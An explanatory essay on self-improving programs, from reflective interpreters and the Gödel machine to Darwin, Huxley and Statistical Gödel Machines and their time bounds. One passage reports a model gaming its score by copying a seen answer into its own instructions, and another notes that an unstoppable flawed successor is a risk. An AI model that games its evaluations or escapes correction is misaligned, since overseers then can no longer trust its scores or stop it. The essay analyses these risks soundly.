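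3. For an application (M N), it evaluates both parts and passes the value of N to the value of M.

Suppose the table gives y the value 5, and the expression is (λx.x y), which applies the function "return the input" to y. By the third rule, the interpreter evaluates λx.x and y, and passes 5 to the resulting procedure. The procedure records that x is 5 and evaluates x, which gives 5.

These rules are lambda calculus expressions, so one interpreter can run another. A program can then inspect the interpreter that runs it, and perhaps the interpreter that runs that one. Researchers in the 1980s called this arrangement a reflective tower, and in theory it has no end in either direction.

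Steunebrink built a system called Sleight that needs only one interpreter instead of an infinite tower of them. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he explains that Sleight keeps a stack of saved interpreter states. Where a program in the tower would move up to the interpreter above it, Sleight takes a state off the stack and continues from there. To move back down, it puts the current state on the stack. He calls this design a "reflective bungalow". He also objects to the infinite tower because the meaning of its programs would rest on an endless or circular series of definitions.

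Sleight consists of a compiler, which translates programs from the language Scheme, and a virtual machine that runs the translated code. Programs can read and change the virtual machine's internal registers, including the call stack (the record of unfinished function calls) and all variables. Since Sleight stores all code in variables, a program can also rewrite its own code while it runs. A program can easily disable itself this way, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine.

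The timing of self-inspection matters too. Steunebrink gives the example of a machine that may change anything in its memory, but only at two o'clock each night. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer of the time, this gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second.

By default, Sleight pauses a process while another process inspects it. It can also let the process continue, in which case a program can inspect itself and observe changes caused by the inspection. The Gödel machine's instruction state2theorem has to avoid this situation.

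### What remained to be done

In the interview, Steunebrink said he considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine as a whole was still in progress. At the time, he was encoding Sleight's rules for running programs in a program that was itself run by Sleight. He said the rules were extremely simple, but he thought Löb's theorem might cause difficulties.

He did not know how well existing provers would work in a Gödel machine. They usually assume that the facts they reason about stay fixed during the proof, whereas a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running program it reasons about. It also has to account for the time its own reasoning takes.

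Alternatively, the agent can modify a copy of itself and leave the original running, much as it might build a successor. This avoids damage to the only working version, but Steunebrink points out that a flawed and powerful successor may be impossible to stop. The agent must still decide whether to study its running state or a snapshot of it.

Steunebrink doubted that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He thought people might have to test and correct a growing system much as they raise children, and he worked on a second project that took this approach as a hedge.

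No full implementation appears to have followed. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe a later system, Holon, that combines symbolic and numerical inference. It is meant to work out the properties of a whole from those of its parts, including whether some desired property can be preserved. Holon is not a Gödel machine, though it reflects the same interest in systems that reason about themselves.

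### Reflection inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them. Its developers face a version of the self-improvement problem when they want to add faster methods of proof without introducing errors. John Harrison's survey *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* discusses reflection, in which the existing prover first proves that the new method is correct. Harrison also sees a case for adding methods without such proofs. This makes a final claim of correctness less reliable, but people who use provers mainly to find mistakes may find them sooner.

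Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a more general form of reflection in the proof assistant HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which statements can be about functions as well as individual objects. Their tool supports the step "if φ has a proof in HOL, then φ", which an agent would need to rely on a successor's proofs.

Löb's theorem implies that HOL cannot justify this step on its own. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a sufficiently large type exists, and they aim to make this assumption equivalent to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. It lets them construct a model of HOL ("inner HOL") within HOL itself ("outer HOL").

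The argument from a proof to its conclusion has two parts:

1. Whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Kumar and others had already proved this in HOL4.
2. In one particular model, the inner version of φ is true only if φ itself is true in outer HOL.

Most of the new work went into the second part. For each expression, the tool proves a theorem that connects the expression's text to its meaning. For "Suc x", the number after x, the theorem is that this text refers, in the model, to the model's copy of the number x + 1. This holds if the model also interprets "Suc" and "x" as copies of the originals. The tool proves such theorems for the smallest parts of an expression first and combines them. It then repeats the user's definitions one at a time in inner HOL, so that the model satisfies these conditions.

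According to MIRI's post about the work, *New paper* (2015), the most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism. A polymorphic function, such as one that counts the items in a list, works for lists of numbers, lists of lists and so on without limit. The tool handles only the finitely many versions that occur in the given expression, and it labels every object in the model with its type. Without the labels, a number and a list could share the same copy, and the tool could confuse two versions of a function. Earlier theoretical papers had not revealed this problem.

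The large-cardinal assumption is available only in outer HOL, so inner HOL cannot use it to repeat the step. The same loss of strength limits a series of successors in which each agent verifies a weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the tool with model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and allows the step to be repeated many times. They intend it for verifying that a system always keeps some safety property, even when it can replace all of itself, including the replacement mechanism.

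"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" presents a tool rather than a working self-improver. The tool has no utility function, clock or environment, and MIRI describes toy agents inside HOL as the next goal. The work still shows that a prover can carry out the reasoning in practice, for anyone who accepts its extra assumptions.

### Replacing code after proving it equivalent

Proofs are already useful for a narrower kind of rewrite, in which a faster piece of code replaces a slower one that computes the same function. For example, a loop can compute 1 + 2 + … + n with about n additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only three operations. Induction proves that the two agree for every whole number n. Both give 0 for n = 0. If they agree for n, then for n + 1 the loop gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the formula's value for n + 1.

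This proof is about ordinary arithmetic, which can differ from a computer's. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647. For n = 50,000, the sum is 1,250,025,000, which fits. But the formula first computes 50,000 × 50,001 = 2,500,050,000, which does not fit, so the faster code can give a wrong answer. The proof therefore has to use a formal model of the language in which the code runs.

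*Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into ML* closes this gap for one language. Its tool translates functions from HOL into CakeML, a version of the programming language ML with whole numbers of any size. For each translation, the tool proves a certificate theorem that the CakeML code returns the same value as the original function. If a user has proved two functions equal in HOL, the certificates show that the code for one can replace the code for the other.

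The method also works for demanding industrial code. In 2024 Amazon reported that new machine code for RSA, a standard way of signing digital messages, let its Graviton2 processors produce 33% to 94% more signatures per second, depending on key length. Its engineers used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that the arithmetic was correct for all inputs.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. This saves about 2% of the multiplications, and the saving grows when a program applies the new method repeatedly to larger matrices. Comparing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with their correct values is enough to check the method for all inputs.

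In both cases, a proof or exact check shows that the result is correct, while measuring or counting shows that the method is faster. Separating the two makes the task much easier than a Gödel machine's, because a wrong guess about speed wastes some time but never produces a wrong answer, and nobody has to prove that the search would not soon have found something better. Neither rewrite changed the program that checked it or required axioms about the outside world.

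### Better provers and missing axioms

When Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine in 2003, an obvious objection was that automatic provers rarely found difficult proofs without human help. That objection is now much weaker. Recent provers use a language model to propose steps and a proof assistant, often Lean, to reject the invalid ones, so the model can make wrong suggestions without compromising the proof.

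In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems from the next Olympiad. By December 2025, a later version had taken no more than nine hours to solve 11 of the 12 problems from that year's Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

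Proofs about programs are also difficult because they contain so much detail. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. The proof had around 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code, and the project took about 20 person-years. Automatic provers can do some of this work, but a Gödel machine would also have to reason about running time and about code that includes the prover.

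Even an excellent prover needs axioms. An Olympiad problem specifies everything a solution may assume, and the definition of a programming language specifies what each instruction does. In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber says that a machine can prove theorems about expected reward in an uncertain world if it has the appropriate axioms.

Nobody has a list of axioms that describes a household or a stock market. For a delivery robot, the list would have to cover how often doors are locked, how people react to the robot and how quickly its battery ages, or at least give probabilities for these. A prover can derive what follows from an axiom about the battery, but only measurements can show whether the axiom is true. If it is false, a faster prover may reach a harmful rewrite sooner.

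## Self-improving agents that test changes instead of proving them

Recent self-improving agents change their code, run the new version and compare scores, without using axioms about the world. Schmidhuber's group tried a similar approach in the 1990s, before the Gödel machine.

### The success-story algorithm

Adaptive Levin search uses the success-story algorithm to undo unhelpful changes, and the algorithm also works with many other ways of changing a learner's policy. The learner saves the old policy before each change. From time to time it checks whether reward has come faster since each change, and it undoes any change that fails.

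Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the changes still in force. After every check, Schmidhuber and colleagues require that

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The first term is the average reward per step over the agent's whole life, and each later term is the average since one of the changes.

For example, suppose a learner changes its policy at step 400, when it has earned 40 units, and again at step 700, when it has earned 100. At step 1,000 it has 190 units. It has averaged 0.19 units per step over its life, 0.25 since the first change and 0.30 since the second, so it keeps both changes. By step 1,500 it has only 240 units, and the averages are 0.160, 0.182 and 0.175, so it undoes the second change and keeps the first.

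Each average covers the time up to the present, so an early change gets credit for later changes that it made possible. The policy can include the instructions for changing it, and the same check then applies to how the learner learns. The policy can also decide when to run the check. Schmidhuber (2011) adds in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that this allows the learner to learn to wait until its reward statistics are reliable.

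The evidence for each change is weak, because the learner sees only one history. In the example, it earned 0.1 units per step after step 1,000. If the environment had become harder at that point, the learner undid a good change. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes surviving changes will remain useful. They don't guarantee how fast the learner will improve, and they say no method can keep raising reward in every environment.

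After adaptive Levin search found the fifth goal in the seven-goal maze, its probabilities favoured that solution so strongly that the program for the sixth goal, which differs only in its last instruction, became hard to find. As time passed without reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes to the probabilities, and the search reached the sixth goal sooner. The experiment ended with 63 changes in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm, and took about half as many steps.

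### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. This code, often called a scaffold, contains the model's instructions, its tools and its working procedure. The model itself never changes. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the machine, ran it for 80 rounds, each with the following steps:

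1. The machine picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's log of a task it failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then implements the proposal in a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well, it gets another 50, and the strongest agents get 140 more.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

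Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to be chosen as parents. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) gives the exact weight as σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where s is the parent's score, c is its number of children and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has ten children has about the same chance of being chosen as one that solves 20% and has none.

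The archive and the rule for choosing parents are outside the code that the agents edit. A Gödel machine could replace both if it proved that this was worthwhile.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects. Hidden tests check the agent's changes to the code. On a subset of up to 200 tasks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had learned to edit single passages instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and then have a model choose the best one.

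Each of two control runs removed one part of the design. In one, the first agent made all the edits instead of its improved descendants, and the best score was 39%. In the other, the machine kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent, and the best score was 23%.

The machine had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but some of its improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

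In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The agent's 50.0% score is therefore a poor guide to its ability or its rank among other systems. The rise from 20.0% still shows a change within the study, because the first and the improved agent used the same model and tests.

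### Do the edits fix the failures that prompted them?

The rising score suggests that the machine learns from its failures, but keeping the best of many haphazard edits could produce a similar rise. Rong He found a way to separate the two explanations. When the machine bases an edit on a failed task, it picks that task at random from the parent's failures. If the choice of task does not influence the edit, the new agent should solve that task no more often than the parent's other failures. In that case, if the new agent solves 4 of its parent's 40 failures, the chosen task has a 10% chance of being among them.

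The public logs contain 145 edits suitable for this test. The new agents solved the chosen task in 12 cases, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points for the chosen task, so a large effect is unlikely.

The feedback may still have been useful. Proposals are meant to be general improvements, and a better editing tool may help with every task equally. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal: let the agent edit a range of lines. The agent that implements a proposal is also never shown the failure that led to it.

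A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Rong He simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. Selection alone raised the best simulated score to a median of 51%, while the real run reached 50%. Selection is therefore enough to explain the rise, although the simulation does not rule out other causes.

Judging from the logs, letting agents edit themselves seems to help because it gives the machine more working candidates to choose from. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. Edits by better agents did not raise the score more than edits by weaker agents.

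Edits can be more specific when the editor sees the failure. In a separate experiment, a small language model revised its instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. It then solved the question in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But its accuracy over all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions corrected about 10 answers and broke about 44. Many of the revisions changed a line that limited the answer's length and specified its format. In a second study, where the model could not edit this line, the average loss on new questions was at most one point.

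### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent with a high score may be a poor starting point for further edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent tries 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30, but its two children solve only 10 each. Agent B solves 24, and its two children solve 30 each. A has the higher score, but its clade succeeded in 50 of 180 attempts, compared with 84 for B's clade.

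*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) describes how the machine chooses which agent to expand. It draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, then expands the agent with the highest number. The mean of the distribution is 51/182, or 28%, for A and 85/182, or 47%, for B. With this many results, the draws are usually close to the mean, so the machine almost always chooses B. An agent with few results has a wider distribution, so the machine occasionally chooses it even when its clade has a lower success rate.

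The Huxley machine estimates an agent's potential from the descendants it has already produced, but the next ones may not be similar. This estimate is a rough empirical substitute for part of the target theorem, which accounts for the later rewrites that a switch makes possible.

Darzi and colleagues report the machine's published score as 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and give 78.3% for the newer Mendel Gödel Machine. The two machines used different language models, so the scores do not show which search method is better.

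Their own experiment is a fairer comparison because it gives every method the same model and the same number of test evaluations. It compares Huxley selection with a formula that predicts an edit's value before the edit is run. To fit the formula, they first try 96 edits. The table gives average scores over 12 runs on tasks not used in the search. HumanEval+ consists of short Python problems.

| Model and benchmark | First agent | Best of the 96 edits | Huxley selection | Prediction formula |
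|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Both methods improved on the first agent in all four settings, but the differences between the two methods are small. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the 95% interval for the formula's advantage runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. Darzi and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether their version of Huxley selection counts only an agent's own results or those of its clade, so it may differ from the original.

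*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* goes further and lets a frozen model rewrite both its scaffold and the procedure for improving it. A fixed outer program controls these rewrites. In text-based games of moderate difficulty, progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points. In NetHack, a much harder game, progress did not rise, which the paper attributes to the limits of the model and to uninformative feedback.

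### Accepting a change only on statistical evidence

In all these systems, a lucky test result can make a useless change look good. Wu and colleagues designed Statistical Gödel Machines to limit this risk over a whole run. The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. The machine then divides δ among its attempts.

Testing each change at the usual 5% significance level does not reliably keep out useless changes. If a machine independently tests 40 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

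One way to divide δ is to give attempt k an error allowance of α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)). For δ = 5%, the allowances are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. Their sum never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. The probability of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it also stays within 5%.

For each attempt, the machine proceeds as follows:

1. It uses development data to choose a candidate, then freezes the candidate and the current version.
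2. It sets aside the error allowance for the attempt, which it cannot recover if the candidate fails.
3. It tests both versions on the same newly drawn tasks.
4. It installs the candidate only if a result this good would have a probability of at most α_k for a candidate that is no better than the current version.

Suppose the two versions attempt 1,000 tasks and get the same result on 900. Of the other 100, the candidate solves 62 and the current version 38. If the candidate were no better, its chance of winning each of these 100 would be at best that of a fair coin toss. The chance of 62 or more heads in 100 tosses is 1.05%, which is low enough to pass on the first attempt but not on the second, where the allowance is 0.83%. On the tenth, the candidate would have to solve at least 67 of the 100.

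Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a numerical problem with known answers: choosing how finely to divide an interval when estimating 36 integrals. They made 2,000 runs, each with 40 proposed changes. At the looser of two accuracy targets, a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical machine accepted none and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% versus 75.8%), but it used about nine times as many test comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change also accepted no bad changes, and it used fewer comparisons than the statistical machine.

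In simulations with noisier results, the statistical machine wrongly accepted a change in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% for ordinary 5% tests. Nearly all the wrongly accepted changes had no effect, so avoiding them gained little. The stricter rule also rejected more real improvements. Where the largest possible gains were small, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test, and its final results were worse.

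The learning experiment used a neural network that sorts images into 100 categories. Training with a lower learning rate produced a candidate that was tested against the current network on 25,000 draws. The candidate was right on 3,941 draws that the current network got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current network got right, so the machine accepted it. The accepted network scored 77.4% on a separate set of images, up from 65.4%. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development data, but in a new test it corrected the current network's answer on 401 draws and got 405 wrong that the current network got right, so the machine rejected it.

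This experiment had only two attempts, and an ordinary 5% test would have made the same decisions. In their revised paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count improvements on two other problems, CIFAR-10 and LunarLander, as certified. On CIFAR-10, 25 paired runs showed an average gain of 2.35 points, but one of the lower bounds on the true gain was −80 points.

The certificate also covers less than a Gödel machine's proof. It compares two versions on one fixed measure and does not cover whether a better candidate might appear soon. The agent is also not allowed to rewrite the tests, the rule for accepting changes or the record of the error allowance.

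Wu and colleagues also show that, in a setting like their simulations, the shrinking allowance will almost certainly cause a machine limited to a fixed number of observations per attempt to stop accepting changes at some point, even if real improvements remain. To continue, the machine would need more evidence per attempt or another way of controlling errors.

### When better scores stop meaning better learning

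An agent that certifies changes using new data can detect a change that merely fits the old data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies what happens when an agent can keep expanding the range of rules it can learn.

Their example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 19, it can fit any labels on 20 different points. If coin tosses decide the labels, it can get all 20 right and still do no better than chance on new points. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit can therefore keep raising its score without learning anything useful.

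The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a family of rules can assign labels in every possible way. This dimension is d + 1 for polynomials of degree up to d. Wang and colleagues show that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough examples if and only if the set of all rules it might ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

They propose accepting a change only if the new version does better by a set margin on separate validation data and its family of rules stays within a limit that depends on the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, for instance, the designer might allow degrees up to 10 and reject degree 11 even if it scored better.

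The guarantee is demanding because it has to hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks can fit random labels and still do well on real data. An agent without a limit may therefore still learn, but this theory no longer guarantees that it will.

The agent in this theory changes itself only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility. The proof does not prevent overfitting, because the utility may depend on a limited set of examples. A Gödel machine with such a utility function could also overfit.

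### What an agent loses and gains without proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results show how selection can inflate a score. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the best agent reached 38.0%, up from 14.0%. On the full benchmark, it reached 30.7%, up from 14.2%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

A score can also rise without any improvement in the skill it is supposed to measure. In one of Rong He's experiments, the model copied "Answer: 11", the answer to the question it had just seen, into its general instructions. Testing on new questions reveals this, but it helps less when an agent can influence how its answers are scored. Statistical Gödel Machines therefore keep the tests outside the agent's control. A proof would not help either if the utility function rewarded the score itself.

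Without a proof, an agent also has no guarantee about later changes. The Darwin machine deals with this by keeping old versions in an archive. In the line of agents that led to its best result, two agents scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would need to prove in advance that later gains would make up for such a loss. The archive makes that proof unnecessary, but only because the machine can copy agents and test them in isolation.

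Giving up proof lets these agents improve parts of themselves that nobody knows how to describe in axioms. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, whereas nobody appears to have completed a full proof-based Gödel machine. Proof remains practical for narrower changes, such as replacing a piece of code with a faster equivalent.

The machine with two levers is a constructed counterexample to Schmidhuber's claim that humans cannot find good rewrites where no proof exists. Coding agents are practical evidence against it. Programmers had built an open-source agent that scored about as well on SWE-bench as the Darwin machine's best agent, and had not proved that their design choices would help.

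The claim is more plausible if it is about knowing in advance which changes will help. The Darwin machine's designers wrote some goals themselves, such as preventing the agent from submitting empty solutions. Edits with these goals raised the score by 0.34 points on average, and edits based on the model's own diagnosis raised it by 0.33. The designers' ideas helped about as much as the model's, although models wrote the code in both cases.

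Taken literally, the claim is that such proofs do not exist, which is different from saying that nobody has found them. A Gödel machine with suitable axioms can use test results in a proof. Suppose it tests a new version of itself against the current one and counts only the tasks on which their results differ. Its axioms are that future tasks come from the same source as the tested ones and that, before the test, the new version's win rate on the counted tasks was equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the new version wins 62 of these tasks and loses 38, the machine can prove that the new version's expected share of future wins on such tasks is 63/102, or about 62%. It would still have to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search.

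The axiom about future tasks does not follow from the test results, but people who trust those results make a similar assumption. Without the axiom, the machine may be unable to prove that the new version is better, even though its designers have good reason to install it. Schmidhuber's claim can therefore hold only if the designers give the machine every assumption they would act on.

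## What the time bounds mean for a reasoner with limited time

A Gödel machine with the right axioms still has to find its proofs within its lifetime. The theorems about the searchers give upper bounds on how long that takes, but each bound contains a constant that may be too large for any computer.

### The costs side by side

In the rows for Levin search, OOPS and BIOPS, t is the time the successful program needs, including any checking.

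| Method | Bound in steps | What the constant depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 4t/P(p) | Prior of the successful program p | 100-bit program: 5 × 10^30 · t |
| OOPS | 8t/P(p) to 16t/P(p) | Prior of p, given the frozen code | Four new instructions out of 73: 2 to 5 × 10^8 · t |
| HSEARCH | 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p | Mainly the length of the proof | 1,000-bit proof: c_p is about 10^309 |
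| AIXI(t,l) | L² · 2^L before the first action, then t · 2^l per action | Length limits for proofs (L) and programs (l) | L = 1,000, l = 100, t = 1,000: 10^307, then 10^33 per action |
| BIOPS | 4t/P(w), plus the time for undoing changes | Prior of the successful proof technique w | 30 instructions out of 73: 3 × 10^56 · t |

HSEARCH adds its largest constant to the running time, whereas Levin search multiplies the running time by its constant. HSEARCH therefore has the better guarantee for very long computations, but with the figures in the table, this holds only if the program itself runs for more than about 10^278 steps.

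Schmidhuber writes that the slowdowns of Levin search, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) are typically far above 10^1000. For Levin search, a slowdown of 10^1000 corresponds to a program of about 3,300 bits, or 415 characters of text. The programs that solved the maze and the Towers of Hanoi were much shorter, so this figure is too high for them. A formal proof about a useful program is usually much longer than 415 characters, so the figure is too low for HSEARCH on real software.

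Schmidhuber considers constants beyond 2^500 meaningless and quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". Hutter calls his own constants tremendous, but he notes that people have used Levin search successfully by handling it with care, and he expects the same of HSEARCH. In the maze experiment, this care meant choosing instructions suited to mazes.

### How much depends on the prior

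Suppose the shortest useful proof technique has 30 instructions, each chosen from a set of 73. If all instructions are equally likely, the technique's prior probability is 73^(−30), and BIOPS is slower than the technique by a factor of about 10^56. If a learned prior gives each correct instruction a probability of one half, the factor is 2^30, or about 10^9.

The next table shows the search time for such a technique if it runs for 10,000 steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The times include the factor of 4 for the phases.

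| Probability of each correct instruction | 1/P(w) | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/73 | 8 × 10^55 | 10^44 years |
| 1/4 | 10^18 | 1.5 million years |
| 1/2 | 10^9 | 12 hours |
| 3/4 | 5,600 | 0.2 seconds |

A learned prior can also be wrong. If it gives one instruction a probability of one half, the other 72 share the rest and average 1/144 each. Every place where the prior favours the wrong instruction makes the search 72 times longer. With one such mistake in the 30 places, the search takes 36 days instead of 12 hours. With two it takes seven years, and with ten about 5 × 10^15 years. Even so, the search is faster than with equal probabilities as long as the prior is right in at least five places.

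Some of the probabilities come from the grammar of the programming language. In Schmidhuber's example, the word "While" must be followed by an opening bracket, so the bracket has a probability of 1 and does not lengthen the search. Long programs can therefore have a high prior probability if most of their instructions are predictable.

The designer's guesses are less reliable. In the Hanoi experiment, only three of the seven instructions that solve the puzzle were among the six whose probabilities Schmidhuber had raised, and the other four became less likely. Together, the seven had half the probability they would have had if all 73 instructions had been equally likely. (The search still gained overall, thanks to the earlier solution.)

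Probabilities can also come from a model trained on existing proofs, and recent provers use language models this way. The bound for BIOPS does not include the training time.

Neither of Schmidhuber's theorems about the Gödel machine helps choose a prior. The theorem about BIOPS holds for any prior that gives the proof technique some positive probability, and the Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial searcher. Both therefore hold for a machine that needs 12 hours to find its first proof and for one that needs 10^44 years.

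Schmidhuber ends the Gödel machine paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove them from scratch. Suppose one of these theorems replaces ten of the technique's 30 instructions. If the library contains a few thousand theorems, fetching one takes about three instructions, two to produce its number and one to add it to the proof. The technique then has 23 instructions instead of 30. If all instructions are equally likely, the search is about 10^13 times faster, but the remaining slowdown is still about 10^43.

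### Physical limits

Faster computers help little when all instructions are equally likely. In the OOPS paper, Schmidhuber expected computers to become a billion times faster over the following 30 years. Each extra instruction in a program makes the search 73 times longer, so a billionfold speedup adds fewer than five instructions to the length of program the search can find in a given time. With a probability of one half per correct instruction, the same speedup adds about 30.

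Five instructions are still useful when the program is short. Schmidhuber estimated that such a computer could learn to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi in about a day, without easier training tasks or raised probabilities.

He also expects ordinary computers to run into fundamental problems with heat as engineers pack their parts more densely. Reversible computing is a way around this problem, and OOPS is well suited to it because it undoes every change that a tested program makes. The final physical limit he cites is about 10^51 operations per second for a 1 kg, one-litre computer. At that speed, the search for the 30-instruction technique with equal probabilities would take about 100 years.

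A computer with the mass of the sun could perform about 10^83 operations in a minute. Schmidhuber calculates that a minute might be enough for OOPS to find a new 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. The search needs about 10^81 operations if OOPS is eight times slower than a bias-optimal searcher, which leaves some room for other overhead.

For a 300-bit program with the same running time, Schmidhuber expects OOPS to fail for centuries, because the speed of light limits how fast a computer can gather more mass. Finding the program within 100 years would require a computer with the mass of about 3 × 10^20 suns.

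If each instruction is one of 73 equally likely choices, 200 bits correspond to about 32 instructions and 300 bits to about 48. These limits apply only to instructions that the prior does not already predict, so the search can find a program of 1,000 instructions if the prior makes all but 20 of them nearly certain.

### The cost of the first rewrite

Schmidhuber's main defence against these figures is that a Gödel machine can remove its own slowdown by proving that a much faster searcher is better and switching to it. He adds that the first searcher's limits need no longer matter after a useful rewrite.

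That is correct, but the first searcher has to find this rewrite at its original speed. Schmidhuber allows for "some initial fraction" of the machine's lifetime before the rewrite happens, but a search of 10^44 years would outlast any realistic lifetime. Michael Zhang likewise calls the proof searcher the crucially hard component, since the solver is little more than a starting point.

The defence works best if the first rewrite is easy to find and makes the next one easier. Suppose a technique of five instructions, running for 10,000 steps, can justify a rewrite that installs the learned prior. With equal probabilities, BIOPS finds this technique within 23 hours. The machine can then find the 30-instruction technique in another 12 hours, instead of the 10^44 years it would take with equal probabilities.

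The first search takes far longer if the first technique is longer. It could take 14 years if the technique has seven instructions instead of five, and more than five million years if it has ten.

A five-instruction technique also contains only about 31 bits of information, since each instruction is one of 73. That is far too few to specify good probabilities for every situation, so the technique would have to calculate them from something already in memory, such as earlier proofs. A new machine has only its axioms and initial software, so the designer would have to supply the useful material. The technique would also have to prove that the new prior is worth installing, and Löb's theorem makes changes to the searcher the hardest to justify.

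Small changes, such as a faster subroutine, are easier to justify but achieve little. Even doubling the speed of the whole search would only reduce the slowdown from 8 × 10^55 to 4 × 10^55. To reach 10^9, the machine would have to find and prove about 156 such doublings, one after another.

### The price of a search that finds nothing

Until the first rewrite, the searcher takes time away from the solver. If reward is proportional to the solver's computing time, a machine that spends half its time on a fruitless search earns half the reward the solver would have earned alone.

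A successful search can make up for the loss if it succeeds early enough. Suppose the rewrite multiplies the solver's reward per unit of computing time by m and deletes the searcher, so that the solver gets the whole processor. If the machine lives for T steps and makes the switch at step τ, it comes out ahead of the solver alone when

τ/2 + m(T − τ) > T.

A rewrite that doubles the reward (m = 2) has to take effect within the first two thirds of the machine's lifetime for the machine to collect at least as much reward as the old solver would have alone. A rewrite that raises the reward by 10% has to take effect within the first sixth. If the searcher still uses half of the processor after the rewrite, a solver that is twice as good collects reward only as fast as the old solver would have alone.

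A program's loss is not always proportional to the processor time it gives up. A program that controls a boiler may need only a thousandth of the processor's time and lose nothing by sharing the rest. A walking robot that needs 8 of every 10 milliseconds to keep its balance would fall over if it got only 5.

The designer can make the loss much smaller by giving the searcher 1% of the time instead of 50%. The search then takes 50 times as long, but with 73 equally likely instructions this shortens the longest technique the machine can find by less than one instruction. The reduction is larger with a good prior. At a probability of one half per instruction, it is between five and six instructions.

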